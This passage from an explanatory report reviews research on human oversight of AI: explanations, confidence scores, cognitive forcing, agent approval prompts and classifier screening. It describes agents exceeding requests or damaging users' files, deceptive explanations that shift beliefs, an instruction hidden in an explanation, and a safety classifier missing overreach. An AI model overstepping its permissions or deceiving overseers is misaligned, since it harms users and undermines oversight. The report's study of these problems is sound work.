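It may also be harder to teach people when to trust real AI systems. Mozannar and colleagues first examined a leading question-answering model and found only a few small areas in which it tended to make mistakes, which is one reason they built a simulated AI instead. If a model's errors are scattered, there is no simple rule like "the AI is bad at soccer" to teach.

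### Whether experience corrects trust by itself

If overseers could learn how far to trust an AI just by working with it, employers could skip calibration exercises, which take time. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this possibility in two experiments with physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether that patient recovered. At the end, they rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 to 100.

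| | First experiment (105 physicians) | Second experiment (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug, in both groups | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it, in both groups | 20% | 70% |
| Gave the drug to "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Gave the drug to "less sensitive" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
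| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and still believed them after 60 patients. In the second experiment they also failed to notice that the drug did nothing.

In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions made the labels look accurate. Because they gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the other group. A physician who only counted recoveries would have concluded that the AI was right. To find the mistake, physicians had to compare patients who had received the same treatment. Real decisions can hide an AI's errors in the same way. If a bank rejects every applicant its AI calls risky, it never learns which of them would have repaid.

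That excuse doesn't apply to the second experiment. About 70% of patients in both groups recovered whatever the physicians did, so even a simple count would have contradicted the labels. Since the physicians withheld the drug from about 25 patients on average, they had plenty of chances to see people recover without it.

Vinas and colleagues consider a more charitable explanation, that following the labels might have been a reasonable policy. Physicians learn to follow established protocols unless they have a strong reason not to, and here they knew nothing about the disease, the drug or how well anyone had tested the AI. This could explain the prescriptions, but it explains the ratings less well, because there the physicians gave their opinion of the drug after seeing the results.

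In the Berlin space-capsule experiments, by contrast, people who had never practised on failures seemed to learn from a single missed alarm to catch the next one. One likely reason for the difference is that a missed alarm is obvious once someone discovers the fault, whereas the physicians could tell that the AI's labels were wrong only by comparing recovery rates across dozens of patients from memory.

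Experience therefore seems to correct trust when individual errors are easy to recognise, but to work poorly when the evidence is a pattern across many cases. A running tally of outcomes by label might have helped the physicians, but no group in the experiments received one.

Even with a tally, one overseer learns slowly. Someone who has seen an AI get 18 out of 20 dense scans right knows only that its accuracy on such scans is probably between 70% and 97%. A hospital that pools the checked results of all its radiologists can give each of them a much more precise figure. But overseers can't learn from a colleague's record how often they themselves are right when they feel sure, so each of them needs individual practice with feedback.

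## Changing what the AI shows: explanations, confidence and sources

Calibration exercises try to teach overseers when an AI is likely to be right. A redesign can show that information beside each output, so overseers don't have to remember it. The AI might explain its reasons, show its confidence, or cite the sources of its facts. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* describes explanations as the most widely investigated way of helping people rely on AI appropriately.

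### The argument for explanations

An explanation can be highlights on the words or image regions that most influenced the AI, or a paragraph of reasons from a language model. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a paragraph is a case for the answer and may not describe how the model reached it.

The case for explanations as an aid to oversight has four premises:

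1. Overseers read the explanations.
2. When the AI is wrong, its explanation is visibly worse than when it is right.
3. Overseers notice the flaws.
4. Overseers who notice a flaw reject the answer.

An explanation exposes an error only if all four premises hold for that error. If each premise held for 70% of the errors that met the earlier premises, explanations would expose about 24% of errors (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

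People often don't read explanations closely. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analysed data from 283 people who did the student drop-out task from the group's study of trust. Participants answered before and after seeing the AI's suggestion, which usually came with an explanation. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to pick the answer that the AI had *not* suggested. Of the participants who saw that explanation, 87% did not follow the instruction.

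That figure probably exaggerates the problem. The researchers admit that they hid the instruction too well, and they put it in the easiest case, where every participant already agreed with the AI. But participants spent under five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of all cases. When the AI agreed with their first choice, they took about half as long to make their final choice as when it disagreed.

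Skimming in these cases saves time but is dangerous for oversight. When the overseer and the AI make the same mistake, the AI's answer looks right to the overseer, who then has little reason to read the explanation that might reveal the mistake.

Wrong answers also don't reliably come with explanations that look wrong. Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI that was right half the time. The researchers had used ChatGPT to write explanations for both the right and the wrong answer to each of 12 questions. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answered yes to the Brazil question and then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. The other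 nine may have contained false facts, but they had no contradictions to alert a reader who didn't know the subject.

Even a visible contradiction stopped only some people. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. Most people therefore either missed the contradiction or noticed it and accepted the answer anyway. (The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so the three questions may also have differed in other ways.)

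People may also judge explanations by the wrong features. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams alongside AI systems. The researchers measured 57 features of the AIs' explanations. Two of the best predictors of a correct answer were a language model's ratings of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question and how coherent its reasoning was. The players' choices tracked more superficial features, such as quotations and wording that resembled the question. Only one feature, whether the explanation drew on specific evidence from the question, was among the six best predictors of both correctness and the players' choices. These are correlations, so they don't show that adding such evidence would improve people's judgement.

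### Explanations that persuade

If people treat an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, they will accept more of its answers, both right and wrong. This happened in early experiments and has continued with newer AI.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, tested explanations on tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate, so people couldn't gain much just by deferring to the AI. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test. Around 100 people did each version of each task.

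On the beer reviews, people working alone were 82% accurate and the AI was 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw the most influential words highlighted scored 88%. Highlights picked by hand by one of the researchers also made no significant difference. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining only the AI's chosen answer made people less accurate when that answer was wrong.

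*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found much the same in a used-car experiment with GPT-5.1, a far more capable model. The 240 participants judged whether asking prices were reasonable, with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical specifications, with an explanation for each verdict.

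| What participants saw | Correct final decisions | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 61.8% | 67.8% | 43.8% | 0.31 |
| Separate verdicts and explanations as well | 66.9% | 77.4% | 35.4% | 0.38 |

People became more accurate with the fuller display because they deferred more often to an AI that was usually right. Accepting all of its verdicts would have made them 75% accurate. They caught fewer of the AI's errors, and their ability to tell good advice from bad hardly changed. The display still improved appropriate reliance as the experiment measured it, because every correct final decision counted as appropriate.

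Part of the change came from people treating agreement between the two verdicts as proof that the AI was right. When the verdicts from the photographs and the specifications matched, showing both lowered the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. But the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the verdicts matched. Participants may have thought the verdicts were independent, but both came from the same model and could share its mistakes.

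Showing the two verdicts made almost no difference when they conflicted. That was harmless in this experiment, but in a real system a conflict might indicate an error. The researchers suggest testing a display that shows the separate verdicts only when they conflict, which would avoid the false reassurance when they agree.

Explanations can be especially persuasive when they are false. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI's verdict, either alone or with a reason from GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and could revise their rating. For some headlines, both the verdict and the reason were false.

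A wrong verdict by itself lowered belief in true headlines by about 1.7 points, and adding a false explanation lowered it by roughly another 0.7. For false headlines, the wrong verdict raised belief by about 0.7 points and the explanation added 0.3.

False explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, perhaps partly because an honest explanation often supports what people already believe and so leaves less to change. But false explanations did more harm than a wrong verdict given without an explanation, and that comparison avoids this problem.

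Participants had some defence, because they found an explanation less convincing when its reasons did not logically support its conclusion. However, scoring higher on a test of reflective thinking gave no clear protection. An overseer can reject an illogical argument without knowing the subject, but needs to know that a premise is false to reject a logical argument based on it.

A false explanation can do harm even when the AI's answer is right. In *Don’t be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024), 160 people learned to classify buildings by architectural style. Wrong explanations attached to correct answers made people perform worse both while they had the AI's help and when they later worked alone. They seem to have learned false rules for telling the styles apart. Such explanations could slowly erode the knowledge that overseers need to catch the AI's errors, and an employer who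 checks only final answers would not notice them.

### Making checking cheaper than doing

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) offer a reason why so many explanations fail. They argue that people weigh, perhaps without realising it, the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting the decision right. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task oneself.

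Verification cost is the time and effort needed to check whether an output is correct. Suppose an AI has to find two numbers that multiply to give 8,633. If it shows 89 and 97, the overseer can check the answer with one multiplication, whereas finding the numbers by hand could take dozens of attempts. Checking an AI's explanation of a law school question takes about as much effort as answering the question, so the explanation saves the overseer very little.

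The researchers tested their account with mazes, in five experiments with 731 people in total. Each maze had four possible exits, and an AI suggested one. Its suggestion was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, some also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and some read the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right").

On small mazes (10 by 10 squares) and medium ones (25 by 25), the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On large mazes (50 by 50), people with the highlighted path accepted fewer wrong exits. The written directions did no better than showing no path, presumably because following them square by square was tedious.

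A simple calculation shows how effort could produce this pattern. Suppose an overseer would give five minutes of effort to avoid one error, and that a careful check always finds an error if there is one. Checking is then worthwhile if:

time to check < chance that the AI is wrong × time the overseer would give to avoid an error

With an AI that is wrong 20% of the time, the limit is 0.2 × 5 minutes, or one minute. The checking times in this table are invented for illustration:

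| Maze and display | Fastest way to check | Time | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, exit only | Solve the maze | 15 seconds | Yes |
| Small, highlighted path | Trace the path | 10 seconds | Yes |
| Large, exit only | Solve the maze | 4 minutes | No |
| Large, written directions | Follow the directions | 2 minutes | No |
| Large, highlighted path | Trace the path | 20 seconds | Yes |

The highlighted path changes the decision only on the large maze. On the small one, the overseer would have checked anyway.

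The same calculation implies that people should check more when errors matter more to them. If the overseer would spend 25 minutes to avoid an error, the limit rises to five minutes and even solving the large maze becomes worthwhile. In one of the experiments, participants accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

It also implies that people will stop checking as AI improves. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, the limit drops from one minute to three seconds, and even tracing a highlighted path is no longer worth the effort. To keep overseers checking, developers would have to make checks quicker at the same rate as errors become rarer, or employers would have to give overseers more reason to care. An employer may lose far more from an error than the overseer does, so a check that seems pointless to the overseer may still be well worth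 the employer's money.

Overseers need to know what to check as well as make the effort. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study put in the effort but checked the wrong things. In the mazes, everyone knew what to look for, because a path that crosses a wall must be wrong.

The experiments were also unusually favourable to explanations, because every wrong exit came with a path that visibly crossed a wall. In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this display accepted no wrong exits. But software that can detect an illegal move could discard the AI's answer without an overseer. Overseers matter most where no such test exists. For example, a heatmap over a scan can highlight exactly the right spot even when the AI misjudges what is there.

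The mazes therefore show that explanations can work if they let people verify the answer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* attributes its disappointing result to the lack of such verification. The explanations told participants how the AI had assessed the car but gave them no new evidence about the car. The paper also cites an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who could see how a model reached its prediction were less likely to notice its large errors, perhaps because they were studying the model instead of the case.

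### Links to sources

A link to a source can make a factual claim easier to check. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, each participant saw some of Theta's answers alone, some with an explanation, some with three links to web pages, and some with both. The table shows how often they accepted the answers, and the sensitivity these rates imply.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
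|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The negative values mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers used only questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot test, which meant Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones.

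Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but people with sources still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

One reason is that most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When people did click on a link under a wrong answer, they ended up with the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they didn't click. Clicking may not have caused this difference, since people who choose to click may be more careful in general. Participants also spent longer on a question when they clicked, an average of 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1 minutes when they didn't. Putting the relevant sentence from the source next to the claim would probably save time, though the experiment didn't test this.

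Explanations seemed to make people less likely to want to investigate. After a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, people wanted to ask a follow-up question 65.3% of the time. This fell to 47.1% with sources alone and 27.6% with an explanation. An overseer who finds a wrong answer well explained may stop checking it too soon.

Sources can give false reassurance too. Several participants said that links alone made an answer more credible. This did little harm in the experiment, because all the links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. But Kim and colleagues cite research showing that popular AI search tools often make statements that their sources don't support. An overseer who sees a link but doesn't open it could then be worse off than one who sees no link.

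### Confidence scores

A confidence score takes only a moment to read, and it can help overseers decide which outputs to check more closely. This works only if scores are lower when the AI is more likely to be wrong. An AI that reported its average accuracy for every answer would be well calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help overseers choose which answers to check.

Scores that do vary can help an overseer choose what to check. In the beer-review experiment, the AI was wrong on 8 of the 50 reviews. Its raw confidence scores were poorly calibrated, so Bansal and colleagues corrected them by comparing stated confidence with accuracy on a separate set of reviews. After this correction, the 25 reviews with the lowest scores contained 7 of the 8 errors. An overseer who reread only those 25 could have caught almost all the errors with half the reading.

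The remaining error had a high score, so an overseer who relied on the scores would have been very unlikely to find it. The better confidence scores are on average, the more reason overseers have to skip outputs with high scores, which leaves them less protected against errors the AI makes confidently. If the scores had been unrelated to accuracy, an overseer who checked only the 25 outputs with the lowest scores would have missed about 4 of the 8 errors.

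It is less clear how much the scores helped the participants. They did better with the AI's answer and score than they or the AI did alone. But every group that had the AI's help saw its confidence score, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the answer. Participants also found out after each review whether they had been right, so they could learn how far to trust the scores.

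Bansal and colleagues also used the AI's confidence scores to decide what to explain. The AI showed evidence for its answer when it was confident, and added evidence for the opposite answer when it was less confident. People became less inclined to agree with the uncertain answers, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

Badly calibrated confidence scores can be nearly useless. In Gor and colleagues' trivia tournament, each team chose two AI systems from a pool of 16 and saw their answers with confidence scores. Asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. When teams revised an answer based on the scores, they were right only 52.3% of the time, compared with 92.4% when they relied on their own knowledge. Teams relied on the scores in only 2.2%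 of their revisions, which suggests they realised the scores were unhelpful.

Any office with several AI tools could have the same problem as the trivia players. A confidence score of 90% from one system may mean the same as 70% from another, so people who compare scores can end up favouring the system whose scores are most inflated. An employer could fix this by running every system on the same set of cases with known answers and adjusting each system's scores to match how often it was right. The employer would have to repeat this after each update, and the adjusted scores would be reliable only for cases like those in the set.

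An overseer also learns little about a long output from a single confidence score. If an AI is 80% confident in a 300-line program, the programmer still has to read all 300 lines. Marking the doubtful passages would be more helpful. Spitzer and colleagues describe an experiment in which a coding assistant highlighted the parts that programmers were most likely to need to edit. The programmers reached solutions faster, though they may or may not have missed fewer errors. Kim and colleagues report that only some ways of showing a language model's uncertainty help people rely on the model appropriately.

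### Why displays in cockpits do better

Transparency has fared much better in research on aircraft and control rooms. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Chris Wickens, a psychologist at Colorado State University, describes a 2022 review in which he and his colleagues examined 15 studies. Twelve found that making automation more transparent reduced the harm when it failed, and none found that transparency increased the harm. Wickens calls this one of the great success stories of research on people and automation.

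A count of favourable studies doesn't measure how large the benefits were. Wickens also defines transparency broadly, to include explanations, confidence scores, intuitive displays, access to the raw data, and even training operators beforehand on how the automation works and when it might fail. The count therefore doesn't show that explanations in particular work well.

One display Wickens presents shows how cockpit transparency can differ from an AI's explanation. In the example, the autopilot has two target altitudes. The pilot has dialled in 25,000 feet, but the flight plan requires the aircraft to cross a certain point at 3,500 feet. The display shows both targets and draws a green box around 3,500, the one the autopilot is currently following. A pilot who expected a steady climb to 25,000 feet can see at a glance that the aircraft will meet the 3,500-foot target first.

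This display shows the pilot a fact they can compare with their own intention in a second or two. An AI's explanation is usually an argument, which takes the overseer longer to evaluate and requires more knowledge of the subject.

Control rooms also tend to have evidence that doesn't come from the automation. If a diagnostic aid wrongly reports a leak, the pressure gauge still shows the true pressure. When a language model gives a wrong answer, its explanation comes from the same model and may repeat the mistake. A link to a real source is more like the gauge because it leads to evidence from outside the model, which may be why sources helped Kim and colleagues' participants more than explanations did.

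The operators also differ. Pilots train for years and know what normal readings look like, whereas Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that their participants couldn't answer. Experts might therefore get more out of an AI's explanations than the online volunteers in most of these experiments. A little evidence for this comes from the trivia players, who were about 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when an AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question.

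AI developers could follow the example of cockpit displays and show evidence instead of arguments. A hospital's system could show the relevant blood results beside its diagnosis, and a coding agent could show what its program does with an awkward input. This will work best where a few facts are enough to decide whether the AI is right. If a diagnosis depends on weighing 30 findings against each other, no display can make it as easy to check as an altitude reading.

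Good evidence helps only if people look at it. In the Berlin space-capsule experiments, every reading that could expose a wrong diagnosis was one click away, but some participants didn't open them all. Adding more to the screen won't necessarily solve this, and Wickens advises keeping displays simple to avoid adding to the operator's workload. A radiologist who has to read a confidence score, a heatmap, a paragraph of reasons and three links for every scan may have less time to look at the scan.

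## Changing the steps of review: answering first, delays and prompts

A redesign can also change the order or pace of a review, so that overseers must think about a case before accepting the AI's answer. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make doctors pause before settling on a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites clinical research in which such steps improved diagnoses more than teaching doctors about their biases did.

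### How cognitive forcing is meant to work

Examining every output takes effort, so people tend to fall back on a rule of thumb such as "this AI is usually right". Cognitive forcing interrupts that habit at the moment of decision. It has four main forms:

| Form | What happens | Step it mainly acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Answering first | The overseer records an answer, then sees the AI's and can revise | Looking, and noticing when the two answers differ |
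| Waiting | The AI's answer appears after a delay | Looking, if the overseer uses the time |
| Asking for advice | The AI's answer appears only when the overseer clicks for it | Looking, if the overseer doesn't click at once |
| Partial explanation | The overseer sees some of the AI's reasons and has to work out the rest | Looking and noticing |

Answering first is the hardest of the three to sidestep. It also makes acting on a disagreement with the AI a little easier, because overseers can leave their own answer in place. But it exposes an error only when the overseer's first answer differs from the AI's. If an overseer working alone would make the same mistake as the AI on 30 out of 100 wrong outputs, answering first can reveal at most the other 70.

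None of the four forms does much for overseers' trust in their own judgement, except perhaps by giving them an answer to defend.

These changes all make review slower. A 30-second wait adds more than eight hours to the review of 1,000 outputs, and an overseer who answers every case from scratch loses much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

### Meals, networks and partial explanations

Buçinca and colleagues tested the first three forms on 199 people recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both and explained why. For a quarter of the meals, it suggested replacing an ingredient that wasn't the main source of carbohydrate.

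Some participants saw the AI's suggestion straight away. Others saw it only after answering, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. Another group had no AI. Each person tried two designs. The table shows how well they picked the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
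| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI gave wrong advice about a meal, cognitive forcing helped people resist it, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three forms did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to a simple wait.

Overall accuracy was almost the same with and without forcing, which implies that forcing made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right (about 67%, compared with 72% without it). But d′, calculated from the averages, was roughly 0.5 with forcing and 0.2 without it, so people seem to have become somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, not just more reluctant to take it.

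Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. An employer who chooses the review screen that users prefer may therefore let more errors through.

The researchers also compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with people who don't, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among those high in the trait. Among those low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups gained about equally on the easier task of picking the right ingredient. On hard problems, forcing may therefore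 do least for people who dislike effortful thinking, which would leave a team's weakest overseers further behind.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested the fourth form in two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Each AI suggestion came with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, but they accepted the fewest with a full one.

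That result weakens the case for cognitive forcing, because the full explanation demanded less thought. A likely reason is that these answers are easy to check once everything is visible, like the highlighted paths in the maze experiments. Hiding part of the explanation makes people think but also makes the answer harder to check. Forcing looks more useful for tasks where no display can make the answer quick to check.

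In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people each answer 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes. Everyone answered alone before seeing the AI's advice. One group of 18 then answered questions designed to make them reflect on the advice, and another 18 stated their own confidence. Neither step significantly improved accuracy, though a modest benefit could easily go undetected in groups this small.

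The responses of all 108 people show how little answering first can protect people from an AI's mistakes. They abandoned their answer in 94 of the 203 cases (46%) where they were right and the AI was wrong. They switched to the right answer at a similar rate, in 200 of the 481 cases (42%) where they were wrong and the AI was right.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

The AI's accuracy stayed the same throughout these experiments. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues instead tested whether answering first helps when an AI that has been working well starts to fail (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 2026).

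The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced physicians. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, which also appeared as images on the screen, and classified them as normal or abnormal. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers set its accuracy at 90% for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, then 50%, and finally 0%. In the last block, the images came from different recordings than the sounds, as a further sign that something was wrong.

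Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's verdict before hearing the recording. The other half classified the recording and rated their confidence, then saw the verdict and could change their answer.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, people who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's verdict first. Every verdict in that block was wrong, so these figures are also the shares of wrong advice that people rejected. With 24 people in each group, the 13-point gap alone could be due to chance, but the difference in how the two groups' accuracy changed over the four blocks was statistically significant. There is no sign that answering first helped.

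In the group that answered first, the initial answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so the participants had not become worse at listening. In the first block, the AI alone would have done better than participants did with its help, but from the second block on, participants would have done better working alone.

Few realised that the AI was failing. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 said unprompted that it had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly whether the system had changed.

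Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Participants' confidence in their first answers had fallen significantly by the third block, even though those answers were as good as before. Their trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth block. The researchers tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% may have encouraged people to blame themselves.

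It is plausible, because participants were not told the correct diagnosis during the trials. They could see only that they and the AI disagreed more often. A physician who is right on 75% of recordings and makes errors independently of the AI would disagree with it on about three recordings in the first block and seven or eight in the last. That rise could mean that either the AI or the physician was getting worse, and a physician who believes the AI is 96% accurate will suspect themselves. Answering first makes each disagreement impossible to overlook, so it might even have deepened participants' self-doubt.

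The AI's accuracy always fell in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the decline. The mismatched images coincided with the 0% accuracy, so their effects on the results in the last block can't be separated. Real systems also rarely get everything wrong, and physicians normally know much more about a patient than they could learn from one recording.

The results probably differ from those of the meal experiment because the tasks differ. Anyone who looks at the meal photograph can see the rice that the AI overlooked, so making people look exposes the error. A heart murmur is ambiguous even to someone who listens carefully, so the overseer has to decide whether to trust their own judgment or the AI's. Cognitive forcing can get overseers to form an opinion, but it can't give them grounds for trusting that opinion over the AI's.

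### Approval prompts for AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks as well as giving advice, and many ask permission before a step such as deleting a file or running a command. The agent can't continue until the user responds to these approval prompts, but the user can approve with one click, without thinking about the step.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if one request in 200 were dangerous, a perfect overseer would approve 99.5% of them.

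An experiment in the same article provides better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who believed they were taking part in an ordinary coding study. At some point in each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

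The low overall figure may exaggerate the problem, because the testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. The decline fits habituation, in which people respond less and less to something they see repeatedly. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start.

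Programmers describe the same tendency in themselves. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Many therefore save their attention for these requests instead of giving up on review.

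Reviewers of finished code also seem to become more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews of AI agents' contributions to open-source software, made by 400 repeat reviewers over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews.

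Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient overall. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because comments fell as approvals rose. But better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, and they had no measure of whether the agents' code had improved.

Some approval prompts would be hard to judge even with full attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction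 Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in real products show only the raw command on a single line.

### Asking less often and at better moments

If frequent prompts wear people out, an agent could ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans give people more to disagree with, so many of those rejections may be about taste rather than danger. But they show that people read plans and are willing to refuse them.

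An agent could also stop for review at a few points during the task, which helps because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time, and an early mistake can spoil every later step. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that chooses when to stop by weighing the time a check takes against the time needed to redo work if a mistake is found late.

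They tested it on 48 people who supervised simulated agents doing tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Compared with a single check at the end, the chosen checkpoints cut the average time to a correct result by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. The checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the error came early but added 4.5% when it came late. The study measured speed, so it doesn't show that people caught more errors. But each check was 38% shorter because it covered fewer steps, which might make people less inclined to skip it.

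Fewer prompts do not necessarily mean better oversight. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group decided on every action. Another decided only on actions that an AI model had not already allowed. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

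| Design | Average prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| AI model screens the actions first | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent acted. When the agent asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed each action individually. Setting rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

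Another possible cause of part of the difference in approvals is that the most cautious people had chosen "never" for some categories and so saw fewer prompts, which left more of the decisions to permissive people. But this can't explain why the group blocked less overall, since the total includes everything that "never" blocked. Yan also assigned some people to this group without randomisation, to get enough participants.

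Screening by a model did better. It used little more than half as many prompts as asking the user to approve every action, and its blocking rate was only slightly lower. But this model had passed all seven unrequested actions to the user. If it had wrongly allowed some of them, the user would have had no chance to object to those.

Developers have adopted this kind of screening. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic made the default on several plans in August 2026, uses a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into safe and risky. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier, harder test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. The classifier missed 17% of those, usually because it treated something the user had said as permission. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.

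Screening at these rates could change the overseer's job. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 5 of them dangerous, and a person reviews everything the classifier blocks. If the classifier catches 83% of the dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest, the person sees about 8 requests, and about half of them are dangerous. Without screening, they would see 1,000 requests, of which 1 in 200 is dangerous. Screening makes each request worth reading, but on average nearly one dangerous action goes through unseen.

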